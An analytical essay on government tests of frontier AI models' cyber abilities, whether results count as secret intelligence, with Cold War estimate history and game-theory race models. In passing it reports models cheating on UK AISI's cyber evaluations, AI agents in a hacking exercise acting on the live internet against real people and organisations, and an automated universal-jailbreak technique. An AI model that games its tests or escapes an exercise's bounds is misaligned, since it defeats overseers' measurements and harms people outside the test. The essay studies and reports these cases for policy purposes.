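# Government tests of frontier AI models as intelligence about national capability

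## What a model test reveals, and when a government can make it secret

Governments test frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time, before and after companies release them. Officials can use the results to warn of dangers, such as a model's ability to break into computer networks, and to roughly estimate how far one country's AI companies are ahead of another's. A warning does more good when more people hear it, but states have usually kept their estimates of a rival's strength secret. Officials therefore have to decide whether to treat a test result as secret intelligence about the balance of power, and consider what they and everyone else would lose if they did.

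A British test from the end of 2026 illustrates the decision. On 1 December, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, announced that two models from the American company OpenAI had, without human help, broken into the hardest simulated company network the institute had built. The network had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The announcement, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), came with a technical report.

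*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the test, Zero Energy, which imitates the systems of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The models started from one machine with access to the network but no login details. Their only instruction was to gain administrative control of the research division's Windows systems by recovering the scrambled form of an administrator's password. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The older GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429, and GPT-5.6 Sol, older still, failed every time.

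A government can share what it learns from a test with the company, its own network defenders, its allies or the public. Britain told the public, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on computer security, followed with a post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), warning that progress in frontier models had changed the risks for all organisations. The United States had taken a different course that June, when President Donald Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, directed agencies to develop a classified benchmark for the same kind of ability.

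### How a government tests a model

UK AISI, founded in 2023, aims to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It studied more than 30 frontier systems in roughly its first two years. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and reports from November 2026 use a newer name, CAISSI.

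Much of both bodies' work consists of capability evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do. Testers give the model a set of tasks and score the results. In cyber security, the simplest tasks are self-contained puzzles. UK AISI's puzzles range in difficulty from the level of a technically minded beginner, such as a data analyst, to that of an expert, and they cover skills such as finding software flaws and breaking codes. For one comparison, UK AISI used 70 of these puzzles, allowed five attempts at each and capped every attempt at 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The score was the average success rate.

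Puzzles test one skill at a time, and according to Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, they also lack realism and represent defensive monitoring poorly. The institute therefore began to build cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with realistic layouts and defensive tools. One range, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and UK AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. Claude Mythos Preview, from the American company Anthropic, was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. Both figures are useful because three successes in ten are enough for an attacker who can try again, and the average includes progress that a count of full takeovers would miss.

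A model's score also depends on elicitation, the testers' effort to bring out its full ability through tools, prompts and computing budget. The consulting firm Booz Allen ranked 18 models by their performance in attacks on a test network. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with a score of 13, against 80 for the leader, Claude Mythos. When the firm paired Sonnet 5 with additional software, the result undermined the ranking. UK AISI found in 2026 that raising the usual cap on computing budget changed both the ability it measured and how fast the frontier appeared to move. A low score can result from a weak model or from too little effort by the testers, so a government that compares two countries' models has to put equal effort into testing both.

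Testers must also decide whether to leave a model's protections in place. A safeguard evaluation measures how well those protections hold against people who try to misuse the model. A capability evaluation measures what the model can do without them, so testers want a version that does not refuse. For a closed model, only the developer can supply one. Testers need nobody's cooperation for an open-weight model, because anyone can download its trained parameters. The OpenAI models attacked Zero Energy without their cyber safeguards, so the result does not show what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

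Even a careful test differs from real conditions. Zorz listed several features of Zero Energy that made the attack easier: the simulated company had automated protection on its machines but nobody, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion; one group of Windows defences was off for technical reasons; and a router error gave the models a better starting position than UK AISI had intended. On the other hand, a bigger budget, better tools or a human partner might have improved the results. The research organisation RAND argued in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that evaluations should include active defenders. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so some scores may overstate what the models can do. The British report *When AI Leaves the Lab* (DSIT and NCSC, 2026) cautioned that a high benchmark score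 does not necessarily mean a model can find and fix real flaws.

### Five kinds of finding

A round of testing can produce findings of quite different kinds, and the case for secrecy is much stronger for some than for others.

The most familiar kind of test result is a comparative score, which shows how one model performs relative to another. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on its puzzles as the strongest models released four months earlier. Officials might want to hide such a score so that a rival does not learn where it stands or how closely others are watching. This is a weak argument when the rival can make the comparison itself, as it can with any model on public sale. The test questions deserve more protection than the score, because later results mean little if developers can train a model on them. Testers therefore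 use held-out benchmarks, whose questions stay unpublished even when the scores are released.

Some results matter because they cross a danger threshold set in advance. OpenAI's safety rules define a "Critical" level of cyber ability. A model reaches it if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Before Astra's release, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the model reaching this level. Zero Energy resembles the second route quite closely, although the target was a simulation with no defenders. Such news is useful to every organisation with a network, but also to criminals and foreign agencies, who learn what has become possible and which model is worth stealing. A government that keeps the finding secret gives the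 defenders it chooses to tell time to prepare, but leaves the others unprepared.

A weakness in safeguards is closer to an ordinary software bug. In February 2026 UK AISI described an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks, which are general-purpose ways around a model's protections, against the best-defended systems. Security researchers who find a flaw customarily tell the maker first, and the public once a fix exists. UK AISI has examined how far this custom suits AI. Under the custom, secrecy can end once the flaw is fixed, at least for models that the developer runs on its own servers. Open-weight models are harder because the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

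The case for secrecy is weakest for unintended behaviour, in which a model does something harmful that nobody asked for. On 28 July 2026 UK AISI's security team noticed unusual transfers of data out of its research systems. A week later the institute disclosed in its *Incident Report* that in 10 of 122 runs of one hacking exercise, AI agents had acted on the live internet against real people and organisations. Such a disclosure may well embarrass the testers and the developer, but an adversary can do little with it except check its own models for the same fault, unless the account explains how to trigger it.

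Operational detail is material an attacker could use directly, such as a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) or a list of unrepaired systems. Secrecy is easiest to defend for this material, at least until the software's makers have issued a fix. The models devised new techniques to get through Zero Energy, and some of these might work on real networks. But a government can withhold the code and still announce that a model broke into a hardened network.

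### Test scores and net assessment

Of these findings, comparative scores look most like traditional intelligence about a rival. But they leave out much of what goes into a net assessment, which compares a country's own strength with a rival's to inform strategy and is usually kept secret.

Comparing models alone omits computing power and talent. GPT-6.2 Astra's median break-in used 73.1 million tokens, by Zorz's account. A state with enough chips for a thousand such runs at once is a more capable opponent than one that can manage ten, even if both have the same model. Booz Allen's experience suggests that skilled engineers can get far more out of a modest model than you would expect from its ranking, so the comparison should also include the people who work with the model.

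Testers can also score only the models they can access. While Astra was still unreleased, an analyst who compared the United States with China using released models would have left out the system that OpenAI thought might be Critical. The gap in coverage is wider for Chinese models, because an American agency cannot count on early access to them.

In June 2026 Trump directed the national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Benchmarks cannot measure whether those staff adopt the models or use them well. A high score for an open-weight model is also not evidence of one country's capability alone, because an American agency or a criminal gang can download GLM-5.2 as easily as the Chinese army can.

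### The American rules on classification

People use the word "secret" for several situations that have different legal consequences.

| Status of a test result | Who decides | What binds those who know it | How the restriction ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished | Whoever holds the result | Often nothing beyond the holder's own choice | The holder publishes, or someone else repeats the test |
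| Confidential | The parties to an agreement | The terms of the agreement | The terms run out, or the parties consent |
| Classified | A US official with classification authority | Government sanctions, from a reprimand to dismissal | The date or event on the marking arrives, or an official declassifies the result earlier |

The word "confidential" can mislead, because "Confidential" with a capital letter is also the lowest level of US classification. A company's nondisclosure agreement makes a result confidential in the everyday sense but does not classify it.

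Classification follows the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which still defined the rules in August 2026, according to the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the body that supervises the system, in ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). The order sets four conditions, and a result must meet all of them:

1. The person who classifies it must have original classification authority. The President and Vice President have this power, and so do agency heads and other officials who receive it by designation or written delegation.
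2. The US government must own the information, have produced it or had it produced, or have it under its control.
3. The information must fall into one of eight categories. These are military plans, weapons and operations; foreign government information; intelligence activities, sources and methods, and codes; foreign relations; scientific, technological or economic matters relating to national security; programmes that safeguard nuclear materials or facilities; vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems, infrastructure and the like; and weapons of mass destruction.
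4. The official must conclude that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage.

The expected damage then determines the classification level. Information is Confidential if the expected damage is plain "damage", Secret if it is "serious damage" and Top Secret if it is "exceptionally grave damage". An official in significant doubt about the level must choose the lower one, and an official in significant doubt about the need to classify must not classify at all, though nobody can enforce that rule in court. Classification normally lasts 10 years and can last up to 25, with longer terms for a few subjects such as the identity of human sources.

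Under the order, officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment or to restrain competition. An agency could not lawfully classify an account of a model's misbehaviour just because its own containment had failed, or a poor score just to spare an American company. If only a small part of a document is sensitive, such as one page of exploit code in a test report, the official should put that part in a classified addendum where practicable. An agency can reclassify information after an authorised release only if the agency head approves in writing and the agency can recover the information without drawing undue attention to it. Such recovery is hardly possible for a report on a public website.

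The order also lets officials classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if the compilation reveals a connection that the separate items do not, and that connection meets the usual standards for classification.

People with authorised access can challenge a classification they think improper, and members of the public can ask for a review, but both routes are slow. The appeals panel had more than 1,200 cases waiting in August 2026, by ISOO's count, and over half were there because an agency had missed its deadlines. Frontier models change within months, so an appeal could easily succeed only after the test result had lost its value as a warning.

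Nuclear weapons information is covered by a separate, stricter law, which Executive Order 13526 does not affect. Congress created a category called Restricted Data in 1946, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 kept essentially the same definition. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* defines the category as all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium) and the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified or removed. According to the encyclopedia entry *Restricted Data*, the words "all data" have come to be read as meaning that such information is "born classified", even if no government agency created it. It stays in the category until the government decides to remove it. For data that relate mainly to the military use of atomic weapons, the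 nuclear authority and the Defense Department must agree that they can protect the data adequately as ordinary defence information, according to the text of the statute on GovInfo.

Information is open under the executive order until an official classifies it, but information covered by the Atomic Energy Act is secret until officials declassify it. The Act does not cover a model's skill at breaking into networks.

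### Three results under the rules

OpenAI's own finding about Astra is the simplest case. When a company tests its own model on its own behalf, the government neither owns nor controls the result, so the executive order gives no official the power to classify it, however alarming it may be. The answer changes if the company runs the test under a government contract, because it then produces the information for the government. It is less clear what happens when a company voluntarily gives its results to an agency. The agency controls its own copy and could presumably mark it as classified, but it is hard to see how that would give the government control of what the company already knew. Nuclear weapons are the exception. If a company checked whether its model could help design a nuclear bomb, and the model produced real design information, the output would be Restricted Data from the start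 on the "born classified" reading, even though no official had taken part.

The result of a government test of a company's model easily meets the ownership condition, because the government produces it. An official must still fit the result into a category, which is not difficult, and describe the damage that disclosure would cause. That damage is easy to describe for a working exploit against American infrastructure. For the bare fact that a model has crossed a threshold, the official would have to argue that the news helps attackers or reveals something about American capabilities. The official does not have to weigh the damage from disclosure against the harm to people who go without a warning, so the rules favour secrecy in cases where many people need to know.

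However, a government can often keep such a result from the public without classifying it. NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to their major new models before and after release, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing. Trump's order of June 2026, published in the Federal Register, likewise provides for confidentiality and nondisclosure terms for the models that companies share. The parties can leave a result unpublished for as long as they like. If it isn't classified, the executive order on classification does not subject it to time limits, the right to challenge a classification, or the ban on classifying information to hide embarrassment.

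Cooperation with an ally can make it easier to justify keeping a test result secret than if the same result came from an American test. If UK AISI gave CAISI a finding on the understanding that it would stay confidential, the finding would count as foreign government information, and the Obama administration's order presumes that unauthorised disclosure of such information causes damage. Cooperation does not always lead to secrecy. In July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that the model trailed the leading closed American models in cyber ability.

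With a foreign open-weight model such as GLM-5.2, the government can again classify its own report, but it has no claim on the model. Anyone with suitable hardware, including the Chinese government, can run a similar test, so an official would struggle to describe the damage from releasing a score. CAISI published its evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models in September 2025. Parts of such a report could still be classified. A score on a classified benchmark might reveal how the benchmark works, and a comment on the company's unreleased models might expose an intelligence source. An analyst might also combine public scores with public estimates of Chinese computing power and military use to produce a net assessment. If the combination revealed something that no single item did, the compilation rule would allow an official to classify it.

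## 1957 to 1991: Secret estimates of rival strength in the Cold War

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. That October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on the same type of rocket. American officials needed to know how many of these missiles the Soviets would build but for several years had very little evidence. They made their estimates in secret and then had to decide whom to tell, much as a government does today when it tests a rival's AI models.

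### The missile gap

The main document was the National Intelligence Estimate, a classified report in which the CIA, the State Department and the armed services tried to agree on a forecast. They often disagreed about missiles. In November 1959 Major General James Walsh of Air Force intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of ICBMs within two years, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare. A CIA memorandum, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), lists what each agency forecast in 1960.

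| Source of the figure | ICBMs on launchers, mid-1961 | ICBMs on launchers, mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Walsh, November 1959 | 185 | 640 |
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Later official estimates | 10–25 launchers (September 1961) | 105–120 launchers (October 1963) |

In June 1961 the official estimate was that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 operational launchers. Individual views ranged from "a few" to 125, and the table of contents of that month's estimate, released by the CIA (1961), lists separate positions from the State Department and from the Army and Navy. By then the United States had photographs from Corona, a secret satellite programme. Robert McNamara, the new defense secretary, and Roswell Gilpatric, his deputy, had examined some of them in January. Military Wiki notes that Soviet launchers were large enough to spot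 easily, but the two men found none.

The official figure did not fall until September. According to a memorandum of 6 September published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, analysts had based it on a belief about what the Soviets had been doing for several years, and now thought it "probably too high". Two weeks later, in a new estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the agencies agreed on 10 to 25 launchers and called this a "sharp downward revision". Historians now think there were only a handful. Even the lowest forecast for 1963 was too high.

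Secrecy affected the public argument because newspapers published alarming forecasts of Soviet strength while the evidence against them stayed secret. The armed services used the forecasts to press for bigger budgets. The contrary evidence came from U-2 spy planes, and President Dwight Eisenhower would not show it to his political opponents. According to Weapons and Warfare, he tried to reassure the public without it, but people did not believe him. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that the country had fallen behind the Soviet Union.

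Openness alone would probably not have ended the scare over Soviet missiles, because the secret estimate was wrong too. When Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, briefed Kennedy in July 1960, the agency still expected 150 Soviet missiles within a year. But publishing the estimate would have let outsiders see how weak the evidence was and how much the agencies disagreed, which might have made the public more sceptical of the highest figures.

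The mistake also affected US weapons purchases. In March 1961, six months before the estimate fell, Kennedy asked Congress to speed up the Polaris and Minuteman missile programmes. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Kennedy had other reasons to want them, so the false estimate explains only part of the build-up.

Once officials knew the gap was in America's favour, they decided to reveal it. In a speech on 21 October 1961, Gilpatric announced that American forces could strike back after a surprise attack with at least as much power as the Soviets could use in a first strike. This undercut Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, who had boasted of missiles he did not have. Khrushchev also learned from the speech that his bluff had failed, and some historians count this among the reasons the Soviets put shorter-range missiles in Cuba the following year.

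### The Office of Net Assessment

Even with a correct count of missiles, Kennedy would not have known how a war might go or which side was gaining. In 1973 the Pentagon set up the Office of Net Assessment to study such questions. The Department of Defense (2026) describes its director's task as comparing the "standing, trends, and future prospects" of American military power with those of other countries. Andrew Marshall was the first director, from November 1973 to January 2015.

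Marshall wanted diagnosis more than recommendations. His analysts assessed how the two sides' forces would perform against each other, looked at trends over decades and asked what each side was bad at. They studied how Soviet planners judged the balance, since deterrence depended on what those planners believed. They also asked what the competition cost. Marshall argued for years that the CIA understated the share of the Soviet economy that went to the military. If he was right, the Soviet Union was a weaker long-term competitor than its stock of weapons suggested.

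The office was small, with about a dozen people and a research budget of roughly $20 million, according to *Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust*, an essay by Krepinevich, a former member of its staff. It was also unusually secretive. The political scientist Eliot Cohen, quoted in The New York Times (2025), wrote that many of its products were highly classified and that some went to only one or two readers. A study for two readers can be frank about American weaknesses, but hardly anyone can notice its mistakes, and Congress has difficulty judging whether the work is worth the money. Senator Chuck Grassley pressed the office on this for years. In a letter to the Pentagon, Grassley (2025) cited a contractor's workshop report titled "On the Nature of Americans as a Warlike People".

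On 13 March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Office of Net Assessment closed, its staff reassigned and its contracts cancelled, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025). Yang (2025), in *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment*, warned that closing the office would weaken American analysis of Chinese strategy and raise the risk of miscalculation. In October 2025 the Washington Post reported that Hegseth had restored the office with a lower standing and a smaller budget. The Department of Defense still listed the office and the director's post as disestablished in August 2026, so the revived office may have no director of the old rank.

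### Team B

In the mid-1970s, critics of the CIA suspected that its secret estimates were now too low. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, proposed that independent experts study the same classified data and write a competing assessment. William Colby, the CIA's director, rejected the idea in 1975. His successor, George H. W. Bush, approved it in May 1976. President Gerald Ford faced a strong challenge from the right of his party that election year (Los Angeles Times, 1993).

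Sixteen outsiders, known as Team B, worked in three groups. One studied Soviet air defence at low altitude, and another studied the accuracy of Soviet ICBMs. The third, under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet strategic objectives and caused most of the controversy. Pipes's group argued that CIA analysts had counted weapons while assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. The group believed that Soviet leaders were seeking the ability to fight and win a nuclear war. It also objected to studying each Soviet weapons programme separately, a criticism that the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) still endorses.

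The group was less reliable when it turned this view of Soviet intentions into forecasts. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the Soviets had fewer than half that many. When the group found no sign that the Soviets had deployed a new kind of submarine detection, it suggested that they might have done so without anyone noticing, a way of reasoning that prevents an analyst from ever finding evidence that a rival is weak.

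The Senate Intelligence Committee later judged that outside review was legitimate and that Team B had made some valid criticisms, especially on technical matters. Raymond Garthoff, a diplomat and historian of the Cold War, wrote in a passage quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Team B* that the largely declassified records showed "virtually all" of the criticisms to be wrong. A 1989 CIA review gives his verdict some support. It found that the agency's estimates since 1974 had tended to overstate how fast the Soviets would modernise their strategic forces, so Team B had pushed for higher figures when the existing ones were already too high. Pipes continued to defend the exercise, and in his Commentary article *Team B* he called the critics' version a myth.

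Competitive analysis is a reasonable remedy for secrecy because it gives a closed group of analysts someone to argue with, but here most of the challengers shared the same leaning. Pulcini, in *Breaking the ONE*, a history of how the estimates were produced, refers to the team's "hardline membership". The team's conclusions reached the press within weeks, but its report stayed classified until 1992. For some 15 years the public could hear that experts had found the CIA complacent without being able to check how they had reached that view.

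### What negotiators could tell each other

Secrecy made it harder to negotiate limits on weapons. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki in November 1969, and the two delegations agreed to a complete ban on news announcements and background briefings, as Time's *Smiles and Suspicion at SALT* reported. In the talks, the Americans used U.S. intelligence to describe Soviet forces because the Soviets offered no figures.

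*Cold Dawn* (1973), John Newhouse's history of the talks, reports that Colonel General Nikolai Ogarkov, the senior officer in the Soviet delegation, then took an American delegate aside. Ogarkov told him that the Americans had no reason to reveal what they knew about Soviet weapons in front of the Soviet civilians, since such matters concerned only the military. The Americans already had this information, but Soviet secrecy was keeping it from the Soviet diplomats who were supposed to negotiate limits on those weapons.

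The division continued after that conversation. At a later conference of former officials and scholars, whose transcript the National Security Archive holds, a participant called the lack of transparency about Soviet strategic doctrine a real problem for the United States. Participants then discussed the separation between the Soviet Foreign Ministry and the General Staff. When one part of a government keeps its knowledge from another, a rival cannot easily tell whether the officials it negotiates with understand the danger or can speak for those who control the weapons.

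Rivals could share their reasoning without sharing data. A publication of the PIR Center (2024), a Russian research organisation, quotes a Soviet diplomat's account of a lunch in January 1964 with William Foster, who headed the American arms control agency. Foster argued that both countries could give up large missile defence systems. The Soviets were then building one around Moscow and regarded defence as moral and offence as immoral. According to the PIR Center, the American reasoning eventually reached Soviet leaders, and the two sides agreed to negotiate limits on defensive and offensive weapons together. Data came later, in the SALT II treaty of 1979, which included an agreed list of how many strategic weapons each side had.

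### Publishing to persuade

The Reagan administration made intelligence public to persuade Congress, allied governments and the public that the Soviet threat justified more defence spending. In 1981 the Pentagon published *Soviet Military Power*, a glossy illustrated survey of Soviet forces, and it issued new editions almost every year until 1991. The series gave ordinary readers far more detail than before, but the Pentagon chose what to include. It often used artists' paintings in place of classified satellite photographs, so readers could not check the pictures against the evidence. The Soviet government responded in 1982 with *Whence the Threat to Peace*, a booklet about American forces.

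One claim eventually got an independent check. Editions from the mid-1980s showed lasers at Sary Shagan, a test range in Kazakhstan, and suggested that they might be able to attack satellites. In July 1989 the Soviets let a group of American scientists and members of Congress visit the site, and the visitors found lasers far too weak for that. Publishing the claim had not been enough to correct the error, because outsiders needed to inspect the lasers themselves.

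### When a state gains by revealing

Gilpatric's speech raises the general question of when a state does better to show a secret strength than to hide it. In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), the political scientists Green and Long examined what they call clandestine capabilities, which work only while the rival does not know about them. For example, if a navy reveals a secret way to track enemy submarines, the enemy may build quieter boats. If the navy says nothing, the enemy does not know how weak its own position is and has no reason to behave more cautiously. An earlier essay by Green and Long, *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017), compared the problem to the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviets build a device to deter attack but have not yet told anyone about it.

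Green and Long found that states in a long peacetime competition sometimes reveal such secrets, although many scholars had concluded that they have little reason to. A state is more likely to reveal a capability when it doubts that its rival can respond with countermeasures, and when it could potentially duplicate the capability if the rival did find an answer. A state should conceal a method that it cannot replace and that the rival could easily defeat once it knew.

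Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence*, debated the risk that disclosure helps a technology spread. A state can also reveal a weapon to mislead a rival. Mahnken notes in *Selective Disclosure* that partial information may provoke the rival into spending money on defences against something it only half understands. A rival that knows this has reason to distrust whatever a government chooses to announce.

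Applied to AI, the two conditions support keeping a working exploit secret, because the owner of the targeted software can usually fix the flaw after learning of it. The case for hiding a model's general skill at breaking into networks is weaker, because no single repair removes that skill and a developer that loses one technique can have the model look for another. However, this argument covers only what a state gains against its rival, not the value of the warning to others who could use it.

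### Where missiles and models differ

Estimating AI capability differs from counting missiles in several ways. Analysts could settle whether there was a missile gap because launchers are large, stay in one place and show up in photographs, but nobody can photograph skill at software. A developer can also copy a trained model quickly. And a test score depends partly on the testers' effort, whereas the number of launchers does not depend on the analyst's skill.

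Missile forces also changed slowly enough for the estimates to catch up. By October 1963 American analysts had identified 18 Soviet ICBM complexes with about 220 launchers, according to a later estimate published by the Office of the Historian. The Soviets had begun building all 18 complexes before December 1961, but only about half of the launchers were in service almost two years later, a period in which an AI developer can release several generations of models.

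AI is in one respect easier to assess than Soviet missiles were, because an analyst today can run a Chinese open-weight model directly, while no American analyst could test-fire a Soviet missile. Analysts can also estimate a country's stock of chips and the size of its data centres, which are physical things like launchers. The capabilities of a rival's unreleased models are the hardest to estimate. An analyst in 2026 has much the same problem with them as one in 1960, who had to infer a hidden force from a few signs and a theory of what the rival intended.

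## 1995 to 2024: Formal models of what rivals do when they know each other's strength

Cold War analysts spent years estimating how strong the Soviet Union was, but they could not show whether the world would have been safer if both sides had known the answer. Political scientists and economists have since used mathematical models to study that question. Their results depend heavily on how hostile the rivals are, how close they are in strength and how much a small lead is worth.

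### Why states mislead each other about their strength

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational governments fight when war is costly and both should prefer to negotiate the result they expect it to produce. Suppose two states dispute $100, and fighting would cost each of them $20. If each thinks it has an even chance of winning, war is worth $30 to each, and both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30. If each is certain it would win, war is worth $80 to each, and no split of the $100 can satisfy both.

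Fearon argued that rational governments with the same evidence would agree on who was likely to win a war. When they disagree, at least one must know something the other does not, such as the quality of its weapons or how long its population would support a war. Both could gain by sharing what they know. But a government may exaggerate its strength to deter a challenge or win concessions, or hide its strength to protect a weak point or preserve the chance of a surprise attack.

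A rival learns nothing from a state's announcement of its own strength, because weak and strong states alike would announce whatever got them the best terms. A state can make its claim more believable by doing something that a weaker state would not risk, such as mobilising troops, but this may raise the chance of war.

A published test score can be better evidence than an announcement if the rival can repeat the test, as it can with an open-weight model. But an open-weight model is already public, and Fearon's problem comes from private information. The results that would do most to correct a rival's mistaken estimate are those for unreleased models, which the rival cannot test.

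States that know each other's strength accurately can still go to war for Fearon's other main reason, which is that a state may be unable to commit to keeping a bargain once its power has grown. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both causes to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and treats the commitment problem as the more serious one. Published scores might make this problem worse, because the weaker state could learn from them how little time it has left to act. In the signalling games of *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), the weaker state does not know whether a rival with a decisive advantage would use it to violate the weaker state's sovereignty, and no capability evaluation can resolve that uncertainty.

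*War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that chance partly determines whether a given dispute ends in war. If so, his theory explains how hidden strength makes war possible but cannot predict how much a published test would reduce the risk of war.

### What inspectors learn besides compliance

Rivals could in principle agree to inspect each other. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) asks why they seldom do, even though the world spent about 2.2% of its economic output on its militaries in 2016. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections revealing only whether a state was keeping the agreement could remove the fear of secret cheating, which is the usual explanation.

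In their model, one state might arm and the other monitors it. Monitoring must make detection likely enough to deter cheating, and they call this the transparency requirement. It must also meet a security requirement, which is that what the inspectors learn doesn't help their own side so much that it would rather attack or build up its own weapons than keep the agreement. If deterring cheating took an 80% chance of detection, for example, and the inspected state could safely allow only enough monitoring for a 60% chance, no agreement would work.

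Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the 1991 Gulf War, even though it had suspended its programmes by 1996. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq feared the United States would use the access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces, because they could count ships through ordinary espionage, without inspectors.

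Coe and Vaynman expected cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships, because cyber weapons are neither large nor visibly different from civilian goods. The same probably applies to AI models. A government can test a rival's open-weight model without permission, much as a navy could count foreign ships. To test an unreleased model, it might need access to the computers that run the model, where the rival may keep other secrets. An agreement might reduce the risk to those secrets by letting inspectors run a fixed set of tests and see only the scores, but the inspectors would have to trust that the rival had given them its strongest model.

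### A race in which precautions cost speed

The danger in these theories comes from war or from an arms build-up. A country might also cause a disaster by building a powerful technology carelessly because it is afraid of losing a race. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled this for teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Their rules are short:

- Each team has a capability, which the model draws at random between 0 and a maximum called µ.
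- Each team chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions).
- The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. Dropping every precaution is therefore worth one full point of capability.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

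Armstrong and his co-authors then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. They did this for three situations, which differ in what the teams know about capability.

When every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, so the risk of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the same lead gives a safety level of 0.6 and a risk of 40%. If the top two teams are equally capable, the winner takes no precautions and disaster is certain.

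The leader gives up some safety because the follower might otherwise overtake it. In the case with enmity of 0.5, the follower is 0.3 behind, so it can win only with a safety level more than 0.3 below the leader's. If the leader chose 0.8, the follower could win at just under 0.5, which would be worth almost 0.5 to it. Letting the leader win would be worth only half of 0.8, or 0.4, so the follower would lower its safety level and overtake. Once the leader has lowered its own level to 0.6, both options are worth 0.3 to the follower, and it no longer gains by overtaking.

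When information is private, each team knows only its own capability. With two teams, each divides its capability by 1 + *e* to get its safety level, again up to 1, so weak teams take the biggest risks. In the no-information case the teams do not even know their own capability, and both choose µ divided by 2*e*, up to 1. The formulas Armstrong and colleagues derived give these average risks of disaster for two teams:

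| Maximum capability (µ) | Enmity (*e*) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

The risk is lowest when teams know nothing, because a team then cannot tell whether cutting precautions would win it the race or only spoil a victory it would have had anyway. Under private information, a reckless team is itself weak, so it wins only if its rival is weak too. This becomes rarer as the range of capabilities, µ, widens, and doubling µ from 2 to 4 cuts the risk to a quarter. Under public information, the danger comes from close races, which are as likely between two strong teams as between two weak ones, so the same doubling cuts the risk by only a little under half.

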